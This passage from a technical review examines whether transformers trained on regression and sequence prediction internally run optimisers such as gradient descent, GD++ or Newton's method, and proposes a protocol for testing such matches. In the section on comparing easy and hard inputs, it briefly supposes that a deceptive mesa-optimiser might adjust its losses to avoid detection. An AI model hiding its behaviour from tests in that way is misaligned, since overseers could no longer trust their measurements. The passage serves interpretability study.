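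Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*, which is low when the distance between the inputs explains most of the variation in the right answer's score. Their other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an answer's score reacts to the vector of $a$ and to the vector of $b$. Taking a midpoint treats both alike, but multiplying them generally does not. They applied the measures to a network with constant attention, which weights every token equally, and to one with standard attention:

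| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also removed all but one circle from the number vectors. The accuracy of the constant-attention network then fell to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza predicts, while the accuracy of the other network did not depend on the distance. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed a good match without this comparison.

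Most networks were less clear-cut than these two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task used circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that networks learn two different algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four types and examined whole groups of neurons at the first layer after attention, where the Clock and the Pizza should differ. The inputs formed the same disc in networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention. This is the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock also had this disc. The method used to compare the networks can detect a real difference, since networks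 that kept the two number vectors side by side instead of adding them formed a doughnut-shaped surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

They also found that neither of the 2023 measures always separates the two types of network, and they describe the gap between the types as small on both. Their figures support that description better for distance irrelevance than for gradient symmetricity, where the statistical distance between the types is 0.78, which they label a very strong difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the findings. It accepts that Clock and Pizza networks differ at a low level, but argues that both carry out the same more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks match can therefore depend on how much detail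 the description includes. For example, the claim that a network takes one gradient step per layer needs more evidence than the claim that it solves least squares iteratively.

### How to get a false match

A reference algorithm with enough adjustable numbers can imitate almost anything. In the worked example, a single gradient step matches the least-squares prediction of 3 with a learning rate of 1.5, and the ridge regression prediction of 1.875 with a learning rate of 0.9375. To match a five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues fitted a learning rate and a second number for each layer, ten in all. The preconditioned gradient descent that Ahn and colleagues study allows a matrix per layer, with up to 100 adjustable numbers in each matrix for ten-dimensional inputs. Fitting these numbers is reasonable because training also tunes the network's learning rate. But if a researcher refits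 them for every new kind of input, the comparison no longer tests the algorithm.

The prompt already contains everything needed to calculate $w$, so a powerful enough probe could recover it from the raw tokens. Recovering $w$ from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network computed it. A useful control is to apply the same probe to the first layer or to an untrained network. Even if the probe does better on a later layer of the trained network, only an intervention can show that the output depends on the information the probe recovers.

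Results from one training run may not hold for the next. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the settings or the initial weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm. Five matching networks are better evidence than one, but they don't rule out frequent exceptions. Even if 45% of training runs ended in some other algorithm, five runs would all match about 5% of the time.

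### Comparing easy and hard inputs

Readers of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation have proposed a test that would need neither a hand-built network nor access to the trained network's internals. Suppose a network has to find the point between 0 and 1 where a polynomial is largest. A network that searches might do equally well on polynomials with one peak and polynomials with many, while one that relies on rules of thumb would do worse on those with many. Similar losses on both kinds would suggest that the network is an optimiser.

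Regression provides counterexamples in both directions. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but it slows down when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. In the worked example, the steepest direction is 3 times as steep as the shallowest, and 13 steps leave 0.5% of the error in the shallow direction. If the ratio were 30, the same number of steps with a suitable learning rate would leave 64%. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore run gradient descent perfectly and still fail the test. The closed formula for least squares would pass without searching, as would a lookup table filled in with the right answers.

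A variant of the proposal is to examine the distribution of the network's losses. If the network tries several candidates and keeps the best, its loss is the smallest of several values and might follow a recognisable pattern. This test fails if the candidates' losses are exponentially distributed, because the smallest of several exponential values is also exponential, so the network just looks more accurate. The test also relies on the network selecting candidates by roughly the loss that the researcher measures. A mesa-optimiser with a different objective may not do this, and a deceptive one might adjust its losses to avoid detection.

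Hard inputs, where the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest is large, are more useful than easy ones for distinguishing candidate algorithms. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to this ratio, while the number Newton's method needs grows only with its logarithm. If the researcher has specified the candidates, how a network's loss rises with the ratio is therefore evidence about which one it might contain.

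### A protocol

For a network trained on regression, a careful comparison could go as follows:

1. Name the rivals before looking at the results. They should include gradient descent, preconditioned gradient descent, Newton's method, ridge regression and least squares, and also a method that does not optimise, such as averaging the targets of similar examples.
2. Fix the tolerances. A match has to be closer than the typical distance between the two most similar rivals, or it cannot favour either. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.1 on a single prediction would be too loose to separate a gradient step from ridge regression, because an answer of 1.95 would match both.
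3. Fit every rival's free numbers on prompts from the training distribution, report how many there are, and then freeze them.
4. Test on prompts from another distribution, chosen because the rivals disagree there. Compare predictions and sensitivities as well as losses, and avoid changes such as rescaled targets that affect all the rivals equally.
5. Intervene on the states that the leading candidate is supposed to use, after writing down the output it predicts for each swap. Include swaps for which the rivals predict something else, and check that irrelevant swaps leave the output alone.
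6. Repeat the whole procedure on networks trained from different random seeds, and report those that fail. To rule out with 95% confidence that more than one training run in twenty ends in a different algorithm, a researcher would need 59 runs without an exception.

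## Single attention layers trained on linear regression

The simplest trained network to compare with the construction is a single linear self-attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems and found that both their predictions and their weights matched one step of gradient descent. Later proofs explain the match by showing that, under certain assumptions, one gradient step is the best such a layer can do.

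### The experiment

Each prompt contained ten examples, each with a ten-dimensional input. Von Oswald and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, drew a new weight vector for each prompt from a normal distribution, and added no noise to the targets. Each token contained both an input and its target, so the layer did not have to pair them. The layer's weights started close to zero, and each training update used 2,048 new prompts.

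The reference algorithm was one gradient step from $w = 0$. Its only free parameter was the learning rate, which the researchers tuned on 10,000 prompts. In this setting, the best single step removes only about half of the squared error left by always predicting zero. Least squares would make no error, because ten noiseless examples determine ten weights. A layer with the same loss as the gradient step is therefore far from solving the problem.

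In five training runs with different random seeds, the layer reached the same loss as the gradient step. On 10,000 new prompts, the two made almost the same predictions, and their sensitivities to the test input pointed in almost the same direction. After a correction for scale, the layer's weight matrices looked like the constructed ones. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also gave a network with the same loss.

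The trained layer and the gradient step still matched when the researchers rescaled the inputs. Both losses rose quickly outside the training range, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones. Doubling the input range makes the gradient step's expected squared error about five times that of always predicting zero. This shared failure is better evidence of a match than shared success would be, because few other methods would go wrong by the same amount.

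When von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly, its loss soon diverged, and so did the loss of repeated gradient steps. The best learning rate for a single step is too large for the steepest directions of some prompts, so repeating the step increases the error in those directions. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, both losses fell steadily for 50 steps. The layer can be applied repeatedly because, like the hand-built construction, it updates the examples along with the test token.

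With some seeds, the loss hardly changed for a long time during training and then dropped suddenly to the level of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

### Why one step is the best the layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that every setting of the layer's weights that minimises the average training loss makes the layer compute one gradient step from zero. The proof assumes that the inputs and the true regression weights come from standard normal distributions, that the targets contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the test token is left out of the keys and values.

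The proof starts from what the layer can compute. Its prediction is $w_{\text{layer}}\cdot x_{\text{test}}$, where

$$w_{\text{layer}} = b\,A\,r + A\,S\,a + (a\cdot r + b\,q)\,m.$$

The layer's weights determine the matrix $A$, the vectors $a$ and $m$, and the number $b$. The examples enter only through the sums $r = \sum_i y_i x_i$, $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ and $q = \sum_i y_i^2$.

The best possible prediction from the examples is $w_{\text{ridge}}\cdot x_{\text{test}}$, where $w_{\text{ridge}}$ is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\sigma^2$. Any other weight vector adds its squared distance from $w_{\text{ridge}}$ to the expected error, so the training loss is

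$$L = C + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_{\text{layer}} - w_{\text{ridge}}\rVert^2,$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the layer.

The layer cannot reproduce $w_{\text{ridge}}$, which requires the inverse of $S + \sigma^2 I$, but symmetry shows how close it can get. When one expands the square, the right answer affects the choice of weights only through the average of $w_{\text{layer}}\cdot w_{\text{ridge}}$. Flipping the signs of all the targets gives an equally likely prompt. The flip reverses $w_{\text{ridge}}$ and $r$ but leaves $S$ and $q$ unchanged, so the terms with $S$ and $q$ average to zero. Rotating all the inputs and the true weights also gives an equally likely prompt. For this reason, the averages of $w_{\text{ridge}}\,r^{\top}$ and $r\,r^{\top}$ are both multiples of the identity matrix. One can therefore replace $w_{\text{ridge}}$ in the average by $\eta r$, with

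$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w_{\text{ridge}}\cdot r]}{\mathbb{E}[r\cdot r]}.$$

Up to another constant, the loss is then the average squared distance between $w_{\text{layer}}$ and $\eta r$. Setting $bA = \eta I$ and $a = m = 0$ makes this distance zero. One step of gradient descent on the total squared error, starting from zero, gives $\eta r$.

The argument works for the uniform inputs of the 2023 experiment even though they do not have full rotational symmetry. It is enough that flipping the sign of a coordinate or swapping two coordinates gives an equally likely prompt.

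The proof also gives the size of the remaining error. For normally distributed inputs without noise, the best learning rate on the mean squared error is $N/(N+d+1)$. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) calculated this in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* for a layer that has to output $w$ itself. The step then leaves $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ of the squared error. With ten dimensions, this is 52% for ten examples and 10% for a hundred.

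### Uneven inputs and the path of training

A plain gradient step works badly when some inputs vary more than others. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Lambda$ and the prompt is long, the step produces a multiple of $\Lambda w$ instead of the true weights $w$. For example, if one input has variance 4 and another has variance 1, the first weight comes out four times too large relative to the second. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best layer in this case takes a preconditioned step, which corrects for the covariance of the training inputs. They drew $w$ from a standard normal distribution. Mahankali and colleagues proved the same when $w$ has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$.

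These results describe the best weights but do not show that training finds them. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, because the layer multiplies its weight matrices together, so training could stop at worse weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, showed that this does not happen under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When run on the average loss over all possible prompts, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from a suitable random starting point.

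Their theorem makes the result of von Oswald and colleagues unsurprising but does not guarantee it, because its assumptions do not quite match the experiment. The theorem applies when the key and query matrices are merged into one, the projection and value matrices are merged into another, and the starting weights follow a particular symmetric scheme. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the separate matrices on finite batches with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

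Zhang and colleagues also showed that the trained layer tolerates several changes between training and testing but fails when the distribution of the inputs changes, because the preconditioner is part of its fixed weights. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix this. Gradient flow still found a global minimum, but the weights there were a compromise that failed under mild shifts. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax attention were more robust, especially after training on varied covariances.

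### How surprising is the match?

A single linear layer can implement few other algorithms, which makes the match less surprising. Ridge regression, least squares and Newton's method all use an inverse that depends on the prompt, or an approximation to one. The layer cannot compute this, because it can only combine the sums $r$, $S$ and $q$, and symmetry makes $S$ and $q$ useless. Of the listed rivals, only gradient descent and its preconditioned version remain. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether training leads to gradient descent when a better solver is also available.

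The proof also hardly uses the fact that the targets come from a linear model. The right answer affects the result only through the learning rate. Mahankali and colleagues showed this by training on targets from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. If rotating the inputs does not change the distribution of targets, the best layer still takes a gradient step for *linear* regression in its forward pass. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use more complex structure in the targets.

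Other experiments by von Oswald and colleagues also suggest that the architecture matters. Layers trained on a small fixed set of prompts, as few as 128 in one case, still came close to the construction, which the researchers took as a sign of the layer's strong bias towards gradient descent. By contrast, a layer with one softmax head could not reach the loss of a gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights they tried. Adding a second softmax head greatly reduced the gap. The unwanted parts of the two heads' key-query matrices were nearly equal and opposite, so they cancelled. Training had found the correction that the researchers derived by hand, which is a less obvious way to do the same computation.

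They also trained a larger network to predict points on sine waves. A multilayer perceptron transformed each token before a linear attention layer made the prediction. For comparison, they trained a second network with its attention weights fixed to the construction. The two networks produced similar curves before and after the attention step. The perceptron made nonlinear regression possible, but the final layer was still linear attention, so the network could again implement few algorithms at that step.

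With ten input dimensions, the two matrix products that determine the layer's behaviour contain 242 numbers, and training brought them close to a solution with one free number, the learning rate. This is good evidence that the construction is learnable, but weak evidence for mesa-optimisation, because a single gradient descent step from zero is only a borderline case of an optimiser. The repeated passes come closer to one, but the researchers added the repetition themselves.

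### A softmax layer that learns a different rule from its teacher

If the architecture largely determines the algorithm, a different kind of layer should learn a different algorithm even when its training data come from gradient descent. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found an example of this in classification. Each example has a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and its token holds the product $z_i = y_i x_i$. A further token holds a weight vector $\theta$, which the layer has to improve. The loss on the examples is

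$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}.$$

This is the exponential loss, which Zhang and Cao treat as a form of logistic regression. They trained a single softmax layer to reproduce one ordinary gradient step, $\theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)$. Instead, the layer learned *normalised* gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tilde\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}.$$

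The softmax causes the division. The gradient is minus the average of $e^{-\theta\cdot z_i} z_i$. A softmax layer can produce the same exponentials, but it always divides them by their sum, which is $n$ times the loss. Zhang and Cao prove that if all weights start at zero, training can change only two numbers: the size of the update and the scale of the scores inside the softmax. With enough examples, these converge to values close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each input coordinate. In their experiments with 20 to 30 input dimensions, the weights showed the predicted pattern.

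The layer could not express its teacher's rule, as Zhang and Cao acknowledge when they call the task "misspecified", so it learned the closest rule it could. In high dimensions, the two rules take nearly the same step, because the loss at the starting vectors used in training is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and dividing by it cancels the extra factor in the learned step size. This explanation fits the theorem better than Zhang and Cao's more ambitious suggestion that transformers do not merely imitate algorithms and may discover mechanisms different from the one that supervises them.

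Normalised and ordinary gradient descent take different steps once the loss changes. If the loss falls to a tenth of its usual training value, the normalised step is ten times as long as the teacher's ordinary step. Zhang and Cao applied the trained layer repeatedly to prompts with normal, Laplace and uniform inputs and different covariances. Its estimates stayed close to those of normalised gradient descent and were consistently better than those of ordinary gradient descent. Someone who compared only single steps on training prompts could easily have identified the wrong algorithm. Both algorithms, however, have the same objective, which is to reduce the loss on the examples.

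### Writing out the intermediate steps

A single layer can also take many steps if it writes each result into its own input. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a language model produces intermediate steps before its answer. In Huang and colleagues' design, the layer outputs a new weight vector $w$, appends it to the prompt as a token, and reads it on the next pass. The current $w$ is visible in the sequence, unlike in the stacked construction.

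The layer divides the work differently from von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The attention score between the current weight token and example $i$ is the error $w\cdot x_i - y_i$, and the value is the input $x_i$ multiplied by $-\eta$. Adding up the products and dividing by $n$ gives an ordinary gradient step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

When the number of examples is only slightly larger than the number of dimensions $d$, one step leaves a substantial error. Huang and colleagues prove that writing out a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ makes this error very small, and that gradient flow can find weights that carry out these steps. The trained layer can continue for more steps than it was trained on, and its small mistakes do not build up when its output is fed back in as input. It also works on inputs with other covariances, as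 long as the curvature stays within the range in which gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ converges.

Unlike the one-step layers, this network clearly has a running solution that it revises in response to errors. But Huang and colleagues supplied most of the algorithm. The training sequences contained the true results of gradient descent, and the layer learned to predict the next result. All the weights outside the required blocks started at zero, and for normally distributed data they stay zero. The weight that subtracts the target from the prediction was fixed at −1. Training only had to bring two matrices, which began with the same eigenvectors, close to the right multiples of the identity. The result shows that a layer can learn to iterate from worked examples, but not that it would learn to do so from answers alone.

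### Least squares with the weights tied together

In *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer*, Tan and Zhao (2026) claim that a single linear layer can solve least squares exactly in one pass. They build the weights from the dataset that the layer is supposed to fit, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that such a layer can do no better than a gradient step. The query, key and value matrices all equal a matrix $L$ with $LL^{\top} = (X^{\top}X/n)^{-1}$, and the output weights are $P = L^{\top}X^{\top}y/n$. The product $LP$ is the least-squares solution, so the weights contain the answer before the layer reads any input.

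To test whether training finds these weights, Tan and Zhao used 500 points from the line $y = 2x$ with a little noise. They kept the query, key and value weights equal, calculated $P$ from the data with the formula above, and trained the single remaining number $L$. It converged to the predicted value. This result was almost inevitable, because the layer predicts the least-squares answer multiplied by $(L^2 s)^2$, where $s$ is the average of $x_i^2$, so fitting the data forces $L^2 s$ to equal 1. The experiment shows that gradient descent can tune one number in a formula already written by hand.

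For new datasets, Tan and Zhao use a different formula, which keeps $L$ but takes the targets from the prompt. With $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ for the covariances of the original and new inputs and $\beta$ for the true weights, it gives

$$\hat w = LL^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_i = \Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,\beta.$$

The trained layer takes one preconditioned gradient step from zero. This matches least squares only if the prompt's inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. If their variance doubles, every prediction doubles, because the layer cannot recalculate the inverse covariance from the new prompt.

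## Deeper networks and competing solvers

A single linear layer can do little with a regression prompt except take a gradient step. A network with several layers could run a much better solver, so it would be more informative if training still led to gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that it did so only approximately. Their networks with several linear attention layers generally reached a lower loss than gradient descent with one step per layer, even with tuned learning rates.

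### GD++

The simplest of these networks applied one attention layer twice, with the same weights both times. Early in training, its predictions resembled those of two steps of plain gradient descent. By the end, they instead matched those of a variant that the researchers named GD++.

In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma\sum_i x_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j) = (I-\gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S=\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

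One attention head can both take the gradient step and transform the inputs. In the plain construction, a token's value holds only the current error, but in GD++ it also holds the input, which the projection matrix multiplies by $-\gamma$. The test input goes through the same transformation as the examples, so the right answer stays the same unless the transformation maps some direction to zero.

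The change helps because it evens out the curvature of the loss. The eigenvalues of $S$ measure how steep the loss is along its main directions, and GD++ turns an eigenvalue $v$ into

$$v\,(1-\gamma v)^2,$$

with one factor of $(1-\gamma v)$ for each of the two copies of $x_i$ in $S$. The prompt with inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$ they become 1.47 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.8. A gradient step of the best length then leaves at most 29% of the error in any direction, compared with 50% before.

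The useful range of $\gamma$ is narrow. In this prompt, a value of about 0.17 makes the two eigenvalues nearly equal. At 0.25, the originally shallow direction is three times as steep as the other, and at 1/3 the originally steep direction vanishes. Trained networks learned values small enough to avoid this. For prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 over 10,000 prompts, and the network learned $\gamma = 0.099$, which would reduce only an eigenvalue of about 10.1 to zero. By the formula, this value lowers the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated best values of $\gamma$ slightly larger than the learned ones, and suggested that the difference arose because their calculation ignored how the eigenvalues are distributed across prompts.

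GD++ computes its correction from the inputs in the prompt, unlike the fixed preconditioner of a single layer.

The evidence for the two-pass network was nearly as good as for one layer. Two fitted numbers, a learning rate and $\gamma$, were enough to match its predictions on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones did not worsen its performance. Plots of the weights of a similar three-pass network showed the construction plus the extra entries that GD++ requires. These networks are also better examples of mesa-optimisers than a single layer, because each pass after the first acts on the errors left by the previous pass.

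### Where the match loosens

The match was weaker for a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer. This network reached a loss close to zero and did better than a ten-pass network with shared weights. GD++ matched its predictions only with a learning rate and a $\gamma$ fitted for each layer, ten numbers in total, and the agreement was worse on inputs far outside the training range.

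Averaging the network's weights with those of the construction worked for only some seeds. The failures may come from misaligned weights, but they still remove the most direct evidence that the network learned the construction. The remaining evidence is that their predictions match, and other solvers with ten adjustable numbers might match the network's predictions too.

The formula for the eigenvalues suggests why separate parameters for each layer help so much. If the largest eigenvalue is $v_{\max}$, a gradient step of length $1/v_{\max}$ removes the error in the steepest direction, so the layer can also flatten that direction by setting $\gamma = 1/v_{\max}$. No eigenvalue is then larger than $\tfrac{4}{27}v_{\max}$, and the next layer can safely take a step 6.75 times as long. If every layer does this, the steps grow geometrically, whereas a network with shared weights has to use one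 step length throughout. GD++ can therefore be much faster than its name suggests, so it is hard to distinguish from second-order methods by speed alone.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks closer to ordinary transformers. A twelve-layer network with four linear attention heads per layer and multilayer perceptrons still behaved much like twelve steps of GD++, and they hypothesised that it approximates that algorithm. One- and two-layer networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, had a higher loss than gradient descent. But they did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training, so they cannot have been running the same algorithm there.

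### What the rivals predict

The main rival is iterative Newton, which Fu and colleagues propose in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Let $E = I - MS$ measure how far its estimate $M$ is from the inverse of $S$. The update $M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$ then gives

$$E \leftarrow I - 2MS + MSMS = E^2,$$

so every update squares the error. A factor of 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03 in five updates. Gradient descent multiplies the error by the same factor each time and would still be at 0.53 after five more steps. The difference grows when the curvature is uneven. If the steepest direction is 100 times as steep as the shallowest and both methods start with a step of length $1/v_{\max}$, reducing the error in the shallowest direction to 1% takes 459 gradient steps but only nine Newton updates.

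Fu and colleagues compared the predictions from successive layers of trained transformers with those from successive steps of gradient descent and Newton's method. Each middle layer advanced the predictions by roughly three Newton updates, while the number of gradient steps needed to match one more layer grew exponentially. The transformers also handled very uneven inputs, on which gradient descent is slow. These results are strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer. They are weaker evidence for Newton's method, because GD++ with separate numbers for each layer can also speed up geometrically. Fu and colleagues' own construction for Newton's method needs about one layer per update, so a network that advances by three updates per layer is not running that construction.

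A network could also compute the least-squares formula directly in a few layers. Its first layers would collect sums over the examples, and a later layer would divide by them. Predictions read from the early layers would be poor, and the error would drop suddenly at the division instead of falling step by step.

The Bayesian account starts from the training tasks. If training used a limited list of weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$, each equally often, the best prediction for a new prompt averages over the list and gives more weight to the vectors that fit the examples:

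$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_k$ is the total squared error of $w_k$ on the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the list contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt is the usual one with targets 2, −1 and 1. The squared errors are 2 and 8, so the first vector gets 95% of the weight, and the prediction for the test input $(2,1)$ is about 1.95. The true answer is 3, but a network that averages over this list can never predict more than 2.

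Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by varying the number of weight vectors in training. When there were few, transformers behaved like the Bayesian average over those vectors and did poorly on new ones. Above a threshold, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve tasks they had not seen in training. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the weight vectors come from a normal distribution, so in that case the Bayesian account makes the same predictions as an optimiser. The account describes which answer the network gives, but not how the network computes it.

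| Solver | What changes from layer to layer | How the error falls | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The remaining errors | By a constant factor | Very uneven curvature, which makes it slow |
| GD++ | The remaining errors and the inputs | Geometrically faster if each layer has its own numbers | Inputs far too large for its $\gamma$ |
| Iterative Newton | An estimate of the inverse of $S$ | By squaring | Very uneven curvature, which costs only a few more layers |
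| Closed-form least squares | Sums over the examples, then a division | Suddenly | Intermediate predictions, which should be poor |
| Average over training tasks | The weight given to each remembered $w$ | No fixed pattern | A $w$ that is missing from the training list |

### Optimisers that arise from next-token prediction

In all these experiments, every prompt was a regression problem, so the training itself demanded a regression solver. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues removed this demand. They trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$, in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix $W$, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random $W$. A good way to predict $s_{t+1}$ is to treat the past as a regression problem, with each vector as an input and its successor as the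 target, and to find a matrix $\Phi$ that makes

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

small. If the transformer does this internally, $L_t$ is its mesa-objective.

Two propositions show that linear attention can express such a procedure. Proposition 1 extends the one-layer construction to sequences. Each token holds the current vector, the previous one, and a first prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$. The key comes from the previous vector, the query from the current vector, and the value from the error of $\Phi_0$. One layer then takes a gradient step on $L_t$ at every position at once.

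Stacking this layer does not give several proper gradient steps. Since tokens cannot attend to later ones, each past example would correct its error using a different and smaller set of examples. Proposition 2 avoids the problem by first transforming the current vector into

$$x = A^{-1}s_t,\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_i s_i^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I,$$

after which one gradient step from zero gives the ridge regression prediction. Attention cannot invert $A$ directly, but it can approach the result by repeated multiplication, using the rule $x \leftarrow s_t + (I-A)x$. If $A$ is just the number 0.5 and $s_t$ is 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct answer of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues use a faster version that also takes account of the previous change in $x$.

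In Proposition 2, the network's running solution until the last layer is the transformed vector $x$. The layers improve $x$ without measuring how well any $\Phi$ predicts the sequence, and the targets enter only in the final step. A network that followed this method exactly would minimise the regression loss, but unlike gradient descent, it would not search for $\Phi$ by trying one and correcting it, a difference that matters for what counts as an optimiser.

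Both propositions need neighbouring vectors in the same token, but the transformers received one vector per token. They learned to combine the vectors in the first layer. In a seven-layer transformer, a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and that layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content. When the sequences showed only part of the system's state, so that one past vector was not enough for a good prediction, the first layer kept several past vectors. The theory also predicts this, because several partial observations together can determine the whole state.

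The earlier regression experiments gave a similar result. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and targets as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped.

### How well the propositions describe trained networks

A single linear layer trained on these sequences implemented Proposition 1 almost exactly. In a six-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained weights were so regular that they could replace the 3,200 numbers in each attention head with 16 averages and keep almost the same performance. Averaging the original and compressed weights also did little harm. This shows that the network is simple, but because the 16 numbers came from the trained weights, it doesn't show that anyone had predicted the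 network's algorithm. The researchers conceded that the compressed formula was hard to interpret as mesa-optimisation or to connect exactly with Proposition 2.

They therefore used probes, and found that both the next vector in the sequence and the transformed vector $A^{-1}s_t$ became easier to recover from layer to layer. They concluded that the network improves its prediction and the curvature at the same time, which is closer to GD++ than to a strict reading of Proposition 2. However, a probe can recover information that later layers do not use.

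In another comparison, the researchers tuned the constants in Proposition 2 for the best predictions, rather than to fit the network, and compared the algorithm's error with that of trained transformers. Three-layer and seven-layer transformers, with softmax and the other usual components, had almost the same error at every sequence length as three and seven steps of the algorithm, respectively. This is good evidence that the two perform similarly, but not that their individual predictions match.

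They also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this hardly affected the loss for any layer except the first, which copies neighbouring tokens and depended on the softmax's nonlinearity. The result counts against the competing explanation that the network finds the most similar earlier vector and copies what followed it, because picking out one match needs a strongly nonlinear softmax.

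The most persuasive test looked for a mistake that the theory predicts but that would not be expected from a network with a general skill at regression. The researchers gave the trained transformers ordinary regression prompts, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, which the networks had not been trained on. If the first layer joins every pair of neighbours, it also creates false examples in which a target $y_i$ serves as the input for the next, unrelated $x_{i+1}$. When least squares is run on data that includes these false examples, its error rises at first and then falls as examples accumulate. The transformers' error followed a similar curve. Placing a specially trained separator token between the pairs reduced the error considerably.

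Von Oswald and colleagues called their networks a toy model of mesa-optimisation and said more work was needed outside such controlled settings. The sequences they used make the result more likely, because regression is close to the best way to predict them.

### Precision and scale

A solver such as gradient descent works on any problem of the right form and can be made as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) found that standard transformers lack these properties.

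Liu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples and five input dimensions, in which the curvature varied by the same moderate amount in every problem. They then made the true weights, and therefore the targets, typically ten times larger, without changing the distribution of the inputs. The transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$.

No solver that is linear in the targets can explain this result. With any such solver, including gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method, ridge regression and least squares, the squared error would grow by a factor of only 100. The transformer's error grew about a million times more than that, so it runs none of these solvers across the whole range.

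Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 64 layers. At first, each extra layer reduced the error more than an extra gradient step did, as Fu and colleagues had found. Then progress nearly stopped, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The smallest error was about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent continued to about $10^{-14}$.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and to apply linear maps with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer transformer that had to multiply pairs of numbers reached only about $10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues also proved that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly for all values. A transformer might therefore approximate an iterative algorithm, with multiplications accurate only for numbers of the size used in training.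 Such a network would do well on familiar prompts, stop improving at some depth, and fail when the targets grew.

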